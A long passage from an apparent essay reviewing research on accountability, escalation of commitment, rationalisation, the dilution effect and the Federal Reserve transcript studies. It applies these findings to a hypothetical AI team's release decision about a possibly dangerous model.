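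In *Over-Accountability*, Gersen and Stephenson (2014) apply this kind of reasoning to government. They use the term for cases where effective accountability makes officials less likely to act in the interests of the people they serve. One form is pandering, which they explain with an example based mainly on models by Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts (2001) and by Maskin and Tirole (2004). In the example, voters think there is a 60% chance that regulating an industry is right. Half of politicians are experts who always know the answer, and the other half get a signal that is right 75% of the time. If all politicians did what they thought best, experts would regulate 60% of the time and the others 55%. Voters who saw a politician regulate would therefore raise their estimate that the politician was an expert from 50% to 52%, and those who saw one decline would lower it to 47%.

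The gap is small, but a politician who cares enough about reputation will sometimes regulate against their own judgment. Politicians without expertise can't do this every time, because then only experts would decline to regulate, and declining would reveal that a politician is an expert.

The same motive can push people away from the expected answer. In another of Gersen and Stephenson's examples, the routine policy is right 80% of the time and only experts can recognise the exceptions. Anyone who takes drastic action therefore looks like an expert, while someone who follows the routine has only a 44% chance of being one. Some non-expert officials will then take drastic action to look like experts, which Gersen and Stephenson call posturing. Whether the economic theory predicts conformity therefore depends on what experts know about their own ability and on which answer the audience associates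 with skill.

Officials may also want to look independent. Suppose that half of regulators serve the public and half serve the industry, that those serving the industry never regulate, and that regulation is right half the time. If public-spirited regulators judge correctly and act on their judgment, regulators as a whole are right 75% of the time, but there is a two-thirds chance that a regulator who declines to regulate serves the industry. If public-spirited regulators always regulate to avoid this suspicion, regulators as a whole are right only 50% of the time. An auditor paid by an AI developer might likewise be too harsh, to show that the fee has had no influence.

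### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its discussions

The best-known test of these ideas comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its members are seven governors in Washington and the presidents of twelve regional banks. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help with the minutes, and members believed the tapes no longer existed. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, chairman Alan Greenspan disclosed that staff had kept written transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to future meetings. Because the news surprised most members, researchers can compare what they said when they thought the meetings were private with what they said once they expected outsiders to read it.

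Members also knew the preferences of an audience inside the room, because Greenspan opened the policy discussion by setting out the policy he favoured. According to the University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), final decisions have historically followed the chair's preference much more closely than any other member's.

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) asked whether publishing transcripts of the Federal Reserve's policy meetings made committee members less willing to disagree. Most formal votes are close to unanimous, so they measured the disagreement that members voiced in discussion. Across 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997, members disagreed with Chairman Alan Greenspan less often after the 1993 decision to publish. This fits Greenspan's warning to Congress that year that publication might leave only "a sterile set of bland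 pronouncements".

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for benefits as well as costs. They focused on the 19 people who were members in October 1993 and compared the four years before the change with the four years after. They counted words, questions and numbers in the transcripts, and measured what each member talked about with a program that groups words into topics. They also analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members give views of the economy that they have prepared over several weeks. In the second, they respond to the chair's proposal, with less chance to prepare.

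After the change, members quoted 53% more numbers in the discussion of the economy. In the policy discussion they spoke longer but made fewer separate statements and asked fewer questions, so the meetings came to resemble a series of prepared speeches. Publication may not explain all of this. The Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which could have removed short interjections, and the economy had also changed.

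Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings, because newer members should react more strongly to publication when outsiders know less about their ability. In the discussion of the economy, newer members increased their use of numbers and their range of topics relative to experienced colleagues. In the policy discussion, they interjected less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Expecting outside readers seems to have made them prepare more thoroughly and then disagree less once the chair had spoken.

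Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's choice of topics affected what colleagues talked about later. Newer members became more influential after the change, particularly over Greenspan, and the researchers conclude that the gain in preparation was at least as important as the conformity. The newer members' greater influence is reasonable evidence that they brought more information to the meetings. It's weaker evidence that the committee made better decisions, because colleagues can take up a topic without learning anything useful about the right interest rate.

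Less disagreement in the transcripts could also mean that members had moved their arguments elsewhere. Greenspan used to visit the governors individually in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. But Hansen and colleagues found stronger results among the regional presidents, who worked outside Washington and had fewer opportunities for such conversations, so private meetings probably don't explain the whole result.

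Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) addressed the quality of the decisions more directly in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*. They coded 5,570 recommendations by 102 members at 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Before publication, governors disagreed with the chair 29% of the time. Publication reduced this by about 10 percentage points. The paper reports a much smaller reduction of 4 points among regional presidents, though its simplest before-and-after comparison implies about 2.

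The researchers then built a statistical model of how members form and state their views, and used it to estimate how often each recommendation suited the state of the economy. Publication made members more accurate in recessions and less accurate in booms. It improved accuracy overall, if both kinds of mistake matter equally. According to the model, this was mainly because members suppressed their personal leanings to look competent and unbiased. Governors tended to favour lower rates and presidents higher ones, and the gap between them narrowed after 1993. Some of the lost disagreement may therefore have come from bias, in which case losing it did little harm.

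These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a different interest rate. The model treats each decision as a choice between a higher and a lower rate, and it predicts about 70% of individual recommendations correctly. Still, its result agrees with that of Hansen and colleagues on one important point, that the harm from conformity did not outweigh the benefits of publication.

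Iaryczower and colleagues also found that publication made the regional presidents' recommendations more sensitive to unemployment in their own districts. They favoured lower rates when local unemployment was high compared with the national average. One explanation is that they expected readers at home to care about local jobs, much as the advertising staff seem to have adjusted to their own departments' supervisors. When economic conditions differed more between regions, the model predicted more policy errors under publication, but no change when discussions stayed secret.

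## Justifying a decision already made

Once the AI team has announced "below the threshold" on Tuesday, it also has to show in Friday's written reasons that Tuesday's answer was competent. Colleagues have heard the answer and may have started planning the launch. If the team now writes that it underrated the gains from extra time, it admits a mistake, whereas if it defends its answer, it may still turn out to have been right. Tetlock told Beck that such defensive bolstering makes people "more extreme and more rigid".

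Reasons for the decision are also easier to find than reasons against it. The team has just agreed that the failures on the longest tasks were what mattered, so those failures come to mind first. Nobody has worked out the case for the opposite answer, and that case would embarrass the people who would now have to work it out.

### Spending more on a failing choice

Psychologists have studied this behaviour mostly in decisions about money. They use the term "escalation of commitment" for continuing to invest in a course of action that is going badly. *The Escalation of Commitment to a Failing Course of Action* (Brockner, 1992) reviews evidence that people do this at least partly because they are unwilling to admit that their earlier spending was in vain.

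In the classic experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played executives. Some chose which of two company divisions should receive $10 million for research, and others learned that a predecessor had chosen. All of them were then told that the chosen division had done either well or badly, and decided how much of a further $20 million to give it. Students whose own choice had done badly gave it $13.07 million on average. The other three groups averaged between $8.35 million and $9.43 million.

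Later attempts to repeat this result have produced less clear evidence. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support.

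In *The Trapped Administrator* (1979), Fox and Staw added a critic, whom Staw's students had not had to face. Business students played administrators whose policy was producing bad results. Fox and Staw varied whether the administrator's job was secure and whether the board of directors had strongly resisted the policy from the start, and measured how much more money the students committed to it. Students committed the most when their jobs were insecure and the board had resisted the policy. Tetlock and colleagues read the experiment as evidence that accountability made people more simplistic in defending their policies and less willing to write off money already spent.

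Another reading is that the administrators were thinking clearly. Suppose that spending another $1 million has a 20% chance of bringing back $3 million and otherwise brings back nothing. The company would lose $400,000 on average by spending it. But a manager who will be dismissed unless the policy recovers has a 20% chance of keeping the job by continuing and no chance by stopping. Continuing is then in the manager's interest but not the company's, and better reasoning would not change that.

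Other people may also reward persistence. In *Staying the course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) ran three preregistered experiments with 3,888 people to test whether escalating commitment signals trustworthiness. They concluded that people who escalate are both trusted and trustworthy. If so, a team that reverses its decision may lose some trust even when the reversal is correct.

Staw (1981), a review of this research, gives the example of a 1965 memo in which George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned President Johnson that once American troops had suffered heavy casualties in Vietnam, the United States could not stop short of its objectives without humiliation. Tetlock also gave Johnson's Vietnam policy as an example of digging in when he spoke to Beck, but added that administrations sometimes do cut their losses.

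### Which demands make people stop

In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Simonson and Staw tested whether a different kind of demand could reverse the effect. Participants made an investment, received bad news about it and decided how much more to invest. The researchers compared six techniques for reducing the second investment. Pala, Vriens and Vennix, in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, summarise the techniques and results:

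| Technique | Further investment |
|---|---|
| Participants outlined the advantages and disadvantages of each option before deciding | Not reduced |
| Participants set minimum targets and agreed to change policy if results fell short | Reduced |
| Researchers eased participants' worries about justifying themselves | Reduced |
| Researchers said that the decisions were a reliable sign of ability | Not reduced |
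| Researchers said they would evaluate how participants made their decisions (process accountability) | Reduced |
| Researchers said they would evaluate how well the first investment turned out (outcome accountability) | Increased |

Both kinds of accountability put participants under scrutiny, but only outcome accountability made them defend the first investment itself. Under process accountability, someone could abandon the investment and still be evaluated well for handling the bad news sensibly. The failure of the first technique matters because decision records often ask for a list of advantages and disadvantages, and people who have already chosen can write one without changing their minds.

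However, these results may not be reliable. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment, keeping as close as they could to the original materials and procedure, and found no effect of either kind of accountability. They also found none in a second experiment with a stronger demand and more participants. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only this attempt to repeat the experiment and records it as failed.

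Moser, Wolff and Soucek, in *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*, studied how people search for information, which Simonson and Staw had not measured. Students played a manager who mentored a trainee through eight stages and received mostly bad reports. At each stage they saw the titles of several messages, such as one about a missing report, and chose which to open. They then decided whether to keep, transfer or dismiss the trainee. Some students read that a committee had selected the trainee, and others read that they had made the selection themselves. Some of this second group also expected to explain the quality of their decision-making to a panel of experts.

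Process accountability made students more willing to give up on the trainee, mainly in the later stages. It also made their reading less biased toward favourable messages, but this effect faded with time. Moser and colleagues suggest that people who must defend their method want more information first, and can get it only by continuing, which commits them further. An AI team that asks for one more round of tests before reconsidering may be in the same position.

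This modestly supports process accountability. The analysis covered 76 students in three groups. The accountable students were also told to gather information carefully and weigh the arguments, so some of the effect could have come from that instruction rather than from the panel.

Other remedies take part of the decision away from the person committed to the earlier choice. According to Pala and colleagues, Boulding and colleagues (1997) found in experiments that handing the later decision to someone else or setting a stopping rule in advance worked better than giving managers better information. Better information did not reduce escalation, because managers distorted it to justify their commitment. *An empirical test of Staw and Ross prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) found conditional support for separating the first decision from later ones in a working organisation.

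Pala and colleagues found that information can reduce investment in a failing decision. They had students write a paragraph in favour of a supermarket's discount strategy and then told them it was failing. Students who received no help still invested about €624,000 of a possible €1 million in it. Those who saw a diagram of how the important factors in the business affected each other invested about €433,000, and those who saw the same kind of factors in a list invested about €489,000, although only the reduction with the diagram was clearly reliable. Students given the diagram or the list were told what to look at, unlike the students who had to outline advantages and disadvantages.

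### Whether people know why they decided

Even a team that wants to explain an earlier decision truthfully may not know what led to it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments, and that they usually explain a judgment by giving whatever cause seems plausible.

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, shoppers examined a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. The researchers also found that outsiders who only read about an experiment often guessed the same causes that participants reported. If participants had been observing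 their own thinking, they should have known something the outsiders did not.

Smith and Miller (1978) objected that many of these experiments compared groups, while each participant saw only one condition and could hardly know how people in the other group had behaved. They also thought the claim was hard to refute, because Nisbett and Wilson could attribute any accurate explanation to a lucky guess. Newell and Shanks (2014) explain the stocking choices differently. Shoppers who work from left to right, and prefer the latest pair as long as it is no worse than the one before, will often choose the pair on the right. They would then be comparing quality, and would be correct to deny that they chose by position.

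In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) accept that answers to "why" questions are often unreliable. But they argue that people who think aloud while working on a problem can report what they are attending to fairly accurately, because they do not have to reconstruct it. On this view, a tester's notes from the day of the tests are better evidence of what the tester was thinking than the tester's explanation a week later.

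Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than about 26% when counting those they later said they had suspected. In the remaining cases, they explained a preference they had not expressed. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had originally chosen wore none. The failure to notice such a swap is called choice blindness.

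The explanations for swapped photographs were about as specific, emotional and certain as those for real choices, so readers cannot use these qualities to identify a true account. The effect also appeared in a survey on moral questions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed two of the statements, and 69% of participants accepted at least one of the reversed versions. Many then argued for the opposite of what they had originally marked.

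Choice blindness does not show that people are usually wrong about choices they really made, because someone who invents reasons when tricked can still remember the real ones otherwise. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment but first guided some participants through a detailed description of how they had made their choice. These participants noticed 80% of the swaps. People may therefore remember much of how they decided if someone helps them go back over it before asking them to defend the result. Four specialists who have discussed a model for a week also have far more to remember than someone who looked briefly at two faces.

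### Reasoning to persuade

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber offer an explanation of why people produce reasons so readily and check them so little. They argue that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade others and evaluate other people's arguments. Someone trying to persuade needs arguments for one side, and it's efficient to start with an easy one and improve it only if the listener objects. A listener needs to reject bad arguments but accept good ones. The theory therefore predicts that people will be biased and lazy when they produce arguments, and more demanding when they judge other people's.

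Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier (2016) tested this prediction in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, using the trick from the choice-blindness experiments. Participants answered reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then evaluated arguments that supposedly came from other people, but one of these was their own. Among participants who did not notice, 56% rejected their own argument in one experiment and 58% did in another. They were more likely to reject it when their answer had been wrong, so they were not rejecting arguments merely because they seemed to come from someone else.

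Mercier and Sperber also cite a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. About one person in ten solves it alone, but Moshman and Geil (1998) found that roughly three-quarters of small groups solved it after discussion. A correct argument can spread through a group because people can recognise it even when they could not have produced it themselves.

Evans (2011) objected to the theory in *Reasoning Is for Thinking, Not Just for Arguing*. People also reason alone to imagine what would happen if they acted differently, and this is useful whether or not anyone needs persuading. Claims about what an ability evolved to do are also difficult to test, since the same experimental results may fit several evolutionary histories. But an organisation can use the difference between producing and judging arguments without settling how it evolved. The AI team is badly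 placed to find the flaws in its own Friday record, and a colleague who took no part in the decision has a better chance. That colleague needs to see the actual argument and be free to reject it.

### Telling an explanation from a rationalisation

A late explanation is accurate if the reasons it gives are the ones that led to the decision. A rationalisation presents reasons found afterward as if they had led to it. People can sincerely believe a rationalisation, as the participants who explained swapped photographs did, and it can be well argued. On Thursday, for example, the team may think of an excellent reason to consider the model safe, perhaps that no attacker would have the extra time it needs. They can properly include this reason in the record if they add that they thought of it on Thursday. If they present it as the basis for Tuesday's decision, readers will think they were more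 careful than they were.

The final record will rarely reveal this, so a reader needs material from before the decision. Dated estimates are probably the most useful. Suppose that on Monday each member privately wrote down the probability that the model was below the threshold, and the answers were 45%, 55%, 60% and 90%. If the result is recorded as clear on Friday, a reader can ask what the first three members learned since Monday. The members may not be able to answer from memory. Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Written estimates also make it harder to excuse a mistake as "almost right" or "just off on timing",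 as Tetlock and Mellers expect forecasters to do when their accuracy is being scored.

Drafts show when a reason first appeared in writing. If nothing written before Thursday mentions the point about attackers' time, that point probably did not determine Tuesday's decision, although somebody may have raised it aloud. Drafts also show which doubts the team removed. The team may have cut a sentence saying that the gains from extra time "could change the conclusion" because a new test resolved the doubt, or because the sentence weakened the case.

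Rejected alternatives are informative if the team took them seriously at the time. If someone wrote a message the week before proposing to call the model "above the threshold" and naming the test that would decide the question, that is good evidence that the answer was still open. An alternative that appears only in the final record, along with its refutation, is weaker evidence, because the team could have chosen one that was easy to refute.

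People who know that someone will read their drafts may write them for that reader, or argue by phone instead. Missing drafts therefore prove little, and a tidy set can mislead. Estimates are harder to fake if each member submits one before hearing the others and nobody can edit it later. Even then, a member who knows what the head of product wants can submit an estimate that supports it.

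## When giving reasons makes judgment worse

Tetlock considers conditions most favourable when experts learn in advance that they must justify a judgment and do not know what their audience wants to hear. These conditions lead people to use more of the information in front of them, which helps if they would otherwise have overlooked something important but can do harm if the extra information is worthless. Having to give reasons can also steer people away from good answers that are hard to defend or explain.

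### Using irrelevant information

Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 undergraduates to judge two people from short descriptions. The undergraduates predicted the average grade of Robert, a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. They also rated, on an 11-point scale, how likely David, a psychotherapy patient, was to be a child abuser. Some read that David had violent sexual fantasies and a drinking problem, while others read that he wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a school.

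A quarter of the undergraduates received only these relevant facts. The rest also received facts that supported the same conclusion, facts that contradicted it, or irrelevant facts, such as that Robert played tennis a few times a month or that David liked to tell jokes. At least 80% of the people who rated the irrelevant facts beforehand judged each one to be of no value. Half of the undergraduates knew before seeing any evidence that they would have to give a tape-recorded interview about how people use information to form impressions. The researchers promised the other half that nobody could trace their answers.

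Anyone who felt they had nothing useful to go on was to answer 3.0 for Robert, roughly the university's average grade, or 6 for David, the midpoint of the scale. The distance between a prediction and these neutral answers therefore shows how much someone had concluded from the evidence. The average distances were as follows:

| Facts received | Robert, unaccountable | Robert, accountable | David, unaccountable | David, accountable |
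|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Relevant and irrelevant | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Relevant and contradictory | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Relevant and supporting | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Irrelevant facts moved everyone's predictions toward the neutral answer (the dilution effect), but they moved accountable people's predictions much further. Unaccountable people's predictions moved 45% of the way to neutral for Robert and 38% for David, while accountable people's moved 82% of the way for both. The difference between the groups was statistically reliable in both cases, though not by a wide margin (F = 5.36 and F = 4.48).

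Accountable people also treated irrelevant facts almost like contradictory evidence. Their predictions were 0.45 points from the midpoint after they learned that David told jokes, and 0.25 points from it after they learned of real evidence against their conclusion. People who were not accountable distinguished between the two much better, with predictions 1.45 and 0.15 points from the midpoint.

The thoughts they wrote down before predicting suggest how this happened. One person inferred that Robert was emotionally unstable because he had never dated anyone for longer than two months, and that this would hurt his grades. Another decided he was superficial because he was cheerful. A third inferred from the tennis that he had a lot of energy, which would help him. They expected to discuss the evidence, so they worked hard to find a use for all of it.

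Accountability seems to have changed how people used the evidence, not just how cautiously they answered. If accountable people had only become more cautious and stayed near the middle of the scale, where an answer is easy to defend, they should have made milder predictions whatever evidence they received. But those who saw only relevant facts were no milder than people who were not accountable, and those who received supporting facts about David made more extreme predictions (3.65 points from the midpoint, against 2.65; F = 6.22).

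The complexity of their thinking explains only part of this change. Among people who received irrelevant facts, those who wrote more complex descriptions made milder predictions, with a correlation of −0.46 for both Robert and David. When Tetlock and Boettger controlled for complexity, the correlation between accountability and the strength of predictions in this group shrank from −0.36 to −0.21 for Robert and from −0.35 to −0.23 for David.

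### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose the AI team starts out thinking its model is equally likely to be above or below the threshold, and a test result then supports an 80% probability that it is above. The team also knows when training ended, how many testers there were, which languages the model can write and how popular it is with early users. Each of these facts is just as likely if the model can break into a power company's network as if it can't.

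A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Each new fact should multiply the odds by how much likelier that fact is if the model is above the threshold than if it is below. For an irrelevant fact this number is 1, so the odds stay where they were:

4 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 4, or 80%

Someone who instead treats each irrelevant fact as pointing to 50%, and averages everything, gets a much lower answer:

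(80 + 50 + 50 + 50 + 50) / 5 = 56%

A less thorough colleague who noticed only one of the irrelevant facts would have answered 65%, so in this case thoroughness makes the error larger. If 80% is the right probability, answering 56% raises the expected Brier score from 0.32 to about 0.44.

Averaging also goes wrong with evidence that is relevant but weak. Suppose a second, independent test would support a probability of only 60% by itself, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Together the two tests give odds of 6 to 1, or 86%, but averaging the first test's 80% with the second's 60% gives 70%, so adding a true argument in its favour would weaken the team's case. According to *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making*, studies have also found that weak supporting evidence can lower people's judgments, a pattern that suggests they use a simple averaging rule.

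Averaging does not explain all of Tetlock and Boettger's results, though. A second fact as strong as the first should leave an average unchanged, yet supporting facts made accountable people's predictions more extreme. The person who thought tennis showed energy was also not treating it as neutral. Some dilution probably occurs because people invent meanings for irrelevant facts, and those meanings partly cancel out.

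### Whether dilution is a mistake, and how reliable it is

Tetlock and Boettger raised an objection to their own interpretation. In ordinary conversation, people mention things because they matter. When a researcher says that Robert plays tennis, participants can reasonably assume that his tennis is relevant to the question, especially if they expect to be interviewed about their answer. On this view, the participants were cooperating sensibly with a researcher who had misled them.

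Igou and Bless tested this explanation in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005). Participants who were warned that some of the information might not be relevant to their task showed no dilution. However, Kemmelmeier (2007) reanalysed their data in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* and found weak support for the explanation, if any. He also pointed out that dilution occurs among auditors, who have to consider that the company they are auditing may be deceiving them. In Meyvis and Janiszewski's *Consumers' Beliefs about Product Benefits* (2002), irrelevant information weakened people's belief that a product would work even after they had acknowledged that the information was irrelevant.

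In *The dilution effect*, Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017) presented the information as evidence in a murder trial, to try to stop participants from treating it as something the researcher had chosen to tell them. The relevant evidence was that the defendant had threatened the victim, and the irrelevant evidence was that he took long strides and wore brightly coloured clothes. Among the 185 participants whose answers they analysed, belief in his guilt rose less when the irrelevant evidence accompanied the threats than when the threats were presented alone.

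This is weaker support than it seems. When no witness was named, participants ended up with almost the same level of belief with the irrelevant evidence (69%) as without it (70%), and belief rose by different amounts mostly because the starting levels differed. When witnesses gave the evidence, the remarks about clothes came from an unreliable one, which may have made the whole case look worse. In a further experiment, participants expected irrelevant remarks to weaken a jury's belief in the defendant's guilt when an unreliable witness made them, but not when a reliable one did. But in the second case, the testimony about the threats came from the unreliable witness and had already lowered belief in the defendant's guilt, so there was little left for the irrelevant remarks to dilute.

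A larger study casts doubt on the basic dilution effect. In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) registered their plans in advance and asked 796 people to predict grades, with or without irrelevant information. They did not find dilution. Tetlock and Boettger's tests of the same effect compared groups of only 20. The new study did not examine accountability, so people who expect an interview might still overinterpret irrelevant facts. But it makes the size of the original effect hard to trust, particularly for predicting grades.

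Professionals may also be better than students at recognising which information they can ignore. The advertising staff in *Do the Right Thing* knew what useful market research looked like and turned to their own judgment when the research was uninformative, whereas the undergraduates had no training in predicting child abuse. An expert judging an unfamiliar kind of system may be more like the undergraduates.

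One possible remedy is to have people consider the strongest clue first, instead of everything at once. *Improving judgment accuracy by sequential adjustment* starts from the finding that people underuse strong clues when they see them alongside weak ones. In some of its experiments, people estimating a diamond's price considered its weight in carats before anything else. The AI team could similarly estimate the probability from its best test before turning to the rest of the file.

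### Choosing what is easiest to defend

When people don't know their audience, they find it hard to predict which arguments will succeed, so they may prefer an option they could defend to anyone. Simonson (1989) used this idea in *Choice Based on Reasons* to explain two patterns in how people choose between products.

One example is the attraction effect. Suppose a shopper is choosing between a television with a picture quality of 7.3 for $390 and one with a quality of 8.8 for $610. The shop then adds a third, with a quality of 8.5 for $650. Nobody should buy it, since the $610 television is both better and cheaper. It also gives no information about whether the extra 1.5 points of quality are worth $220. Yet adding an option like this tends to make the $610 television more popular. Simonson argues that the third television gives shoppers a reason to choose the $610 one. A shopper may not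 know whether quality or price matters more to a spouse or boss, but can truthfully tell either of them that the $610 television beats another one on both.

The other pattern is the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it is the middle one. If a reviewer's preferred answer could lie anywhere from 0 to 100, someone who chooses 50 can be wrong by at most 50, while someone who chooses 0 could be wrong by 100. Simonson found both effects, and both tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others. People who chose the middle or dominating option also made more elaborate and difficult decisions, so the list of options may determine the answer even after long deliberation.

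This seems to conflict with the 1989 experiment on political opinions, in which students facing an unknown listener hardly moved toward the middle. But those students already had opinions on capital punishment and tuition fees, whereas Simonson's theory concerns people who are unsure what they prefer, and the middle appeals more to them.

The AI team could face the same temptation if it must recommend whether to release the model, release it only to vetted customers, or withhold it. The middle option may well be the best, but it would also appeal to a team that has no idea what an auditor will think. It would lose some of that appeal if a manager removed "withhold" from the list, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

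Researchers have found the attraction effect mostly in artificial choices. *The Limits of Attraction* counts only five studies that report it with options that were not highly stylised. It also notes that real shoppers look at the pictures on the screens instead of comparing two numbers. Technical decisions may be more prone to the effect than shopping, because decision-makers often see their options as a table of scores.

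The audience people have in mind may also matter. *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect* compared justifying a choice to others with justifying it to oneself. Accountability to others did not reduce the attraction effect and may have increased it, but the effect disappeared when the researchers made people think about how they might regret their choice. Perhaps beating a third option is a good enough reason to give a stranger but does little to reassure someone who has to live with the purchase.

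Simonson and Nye (1992) extended the argument from products to well-known errors of judgment. They proposed that accountability reduces an error only if people think the correct answer is the one others will approve of. Most people know they shouldn't keep spending on a failing project just because they have already spent money on it, so expecting to have to give reasons can help them stop. It does little for someone who has never learned why small samples are unreliable, because that person wouldn't be embarrassed to trust one.

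Preferring defensible choices can also do harm outside the laboratory. According to Tetlock and Mellers, one harmful effect of accountability is that it draws people to plausible but mistaken reasoning. They cite research on investors by Barber, Heath and Odean (2003). Investment clubs, whose members have to persuade each other, were more likely than individuals to buy shares they could give a good reason for buying, such as those of a company on a list of the most admired firms. These shares did not perform any better.

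### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

Sometimes a judge's best evidence is an impression they cannot explain. Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that Consumer Reports experts had ranked between 1st and 44th. Students who only tasted and rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. Students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam hardly agreed with the experts (0.11). Wilson and Schooler argued that people asked for reasons settle on whatever is easy to say, such as that a jam is chunky, and then adjust their rating to match.

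People who disagree with an expert about jam are not necessarily wrong, but Wilson and colleagues (1993) found a similar result using people's own later satisfaction as the standard. Students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less happy with it a few weeks later than students who just picked one. Neither experiment tested accountability. The jam tasters knew they would not have to hand in their reasons, so the harm came from looking for reasons and not from fear of an audience.

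In a related study, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a film of a robbery and found that those who described the robber's face in words were later worse at picking him out of a line-up. Alogna and colleagues (2014) coordinated repetitions of the study in more than 20 laboratories and found the same effect, though it was smaller. Describing the face just before the line-up reduced correct identifications by about 16 percentage points, while describing it straight after the film, well before the line-up, reduced them by only about 4 points.

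Whether giving reasons harms judgment depends on the task. McMackin and Slovic (2000) asked people either to judge how much others would like a set of advertisements or to estimate facts such as the length of the Amazon. Giving reasons made the judgments of advertisements less accurate and the factual estimates more accurate. Someone estimating the length of a river can break the problem into steps and check each one. It's much harder to do this when judging an advertisement's appeal, so the reasons people give may leave out most of what they were responding to.

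DeCaro and colleagues (2011) found a similar division in the video-camera experiment mentioned earlier, where filming hurt only the learning of categories that have no simple rule. Participants expected others to watch the recording, and they seem to have stopped relying on their impressions and tried explicit rules that did not work. Pressure to earn a bonus for themselves and a partner instead hurt participants' learning of categories with a simple rule.

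Having to justify a judgment may not have the same effect as being filmed. In one of the bug tasks, remembering past cases also worked better than using explicit rules, but people who had to justify their judgments were no more likely than others to switch to rules.

### Which expertise is at risk

Experts have the most to lose from having to give reasons when they have learned from many cases with prompt feedback and recognise patterns faster than they can describe them. A radiologist may sense that a scan is abnormal before finding the abnormality. An experienced tester may notice that a model's failures look odd, perhaps because the test software has crashed and not because the model lacks the skill. If the tester leaves this out of the record because they can't say what is odd, the team loses information. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge has much less to lose, since the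 calculation already consists of steps that can be written down.

But exempting experts from giving reasons would also make their mistakes harder to catch. Chapman and Chapman (1967) studied a test in which psychologists interpreted patients' drawings of people. Many clinicians believed that suspicious patients drew unusual eyes, although research had found no such connection. When the Chapmans showed students drawings paired with symptoms at random, the students reported seeing the same connection. The clinicians' experience had apparently strengthened an assumption that anyone might make, which would have felt to them like expertise. Grove and colleagues (2000) compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas across 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts clearly did better in only a small minority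 of studies.

Kahneman and Klein (2009), long on opposite sides of this dispute, agreed that an intuition should be trusted only when the situation contains regular patterns and the expert has had enough practice with feedback to learn them. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions are met. The tester's sense that the software has crashed deserves attention, because the tester has probably seen hundreds of crashes and found out the cause each time. A feeling that the model would be harmless in an attacker's hands deserves much less, because hardly anyone has had the chance to learn from being wrong about that.

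## Process and outcome accountability in laboratory tasks

The AI team may expect a reviewer to ask how it reached its answer (process accountability), or it may expect managers to judge it later by whether the answer was right (outcome accountability). Psychologists who compared the two mostly concluded that process accountability improves people's judgment and outcome accountability harms it. *Contingencies*, De Langhe's 2011 dissertation, describes earlier findings as suggesting that process accountability is "consistently more desirable and uniformly superior", and names only one exception. Much of the evidence came from students, but Doney and Armstrong (1996) found the same difference among purchasing professionals.

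### The case for judging methods

One argument for this view is that people may worry more when only the result counts, because they rarely have full control over how a decision turns out. Researchers have drawn on a theory by Janis and Mann (1977) to argue that this stress narrows attention. Having to explain a method, on the other hand, is supposed to make people attend closely and use the evidence evenly. De Dreu and colleagues (2006), for instance, had people read a description of a group discussion. Those who were process accountable later remembered more of the negotiation tactics in it than those who were not accountable.

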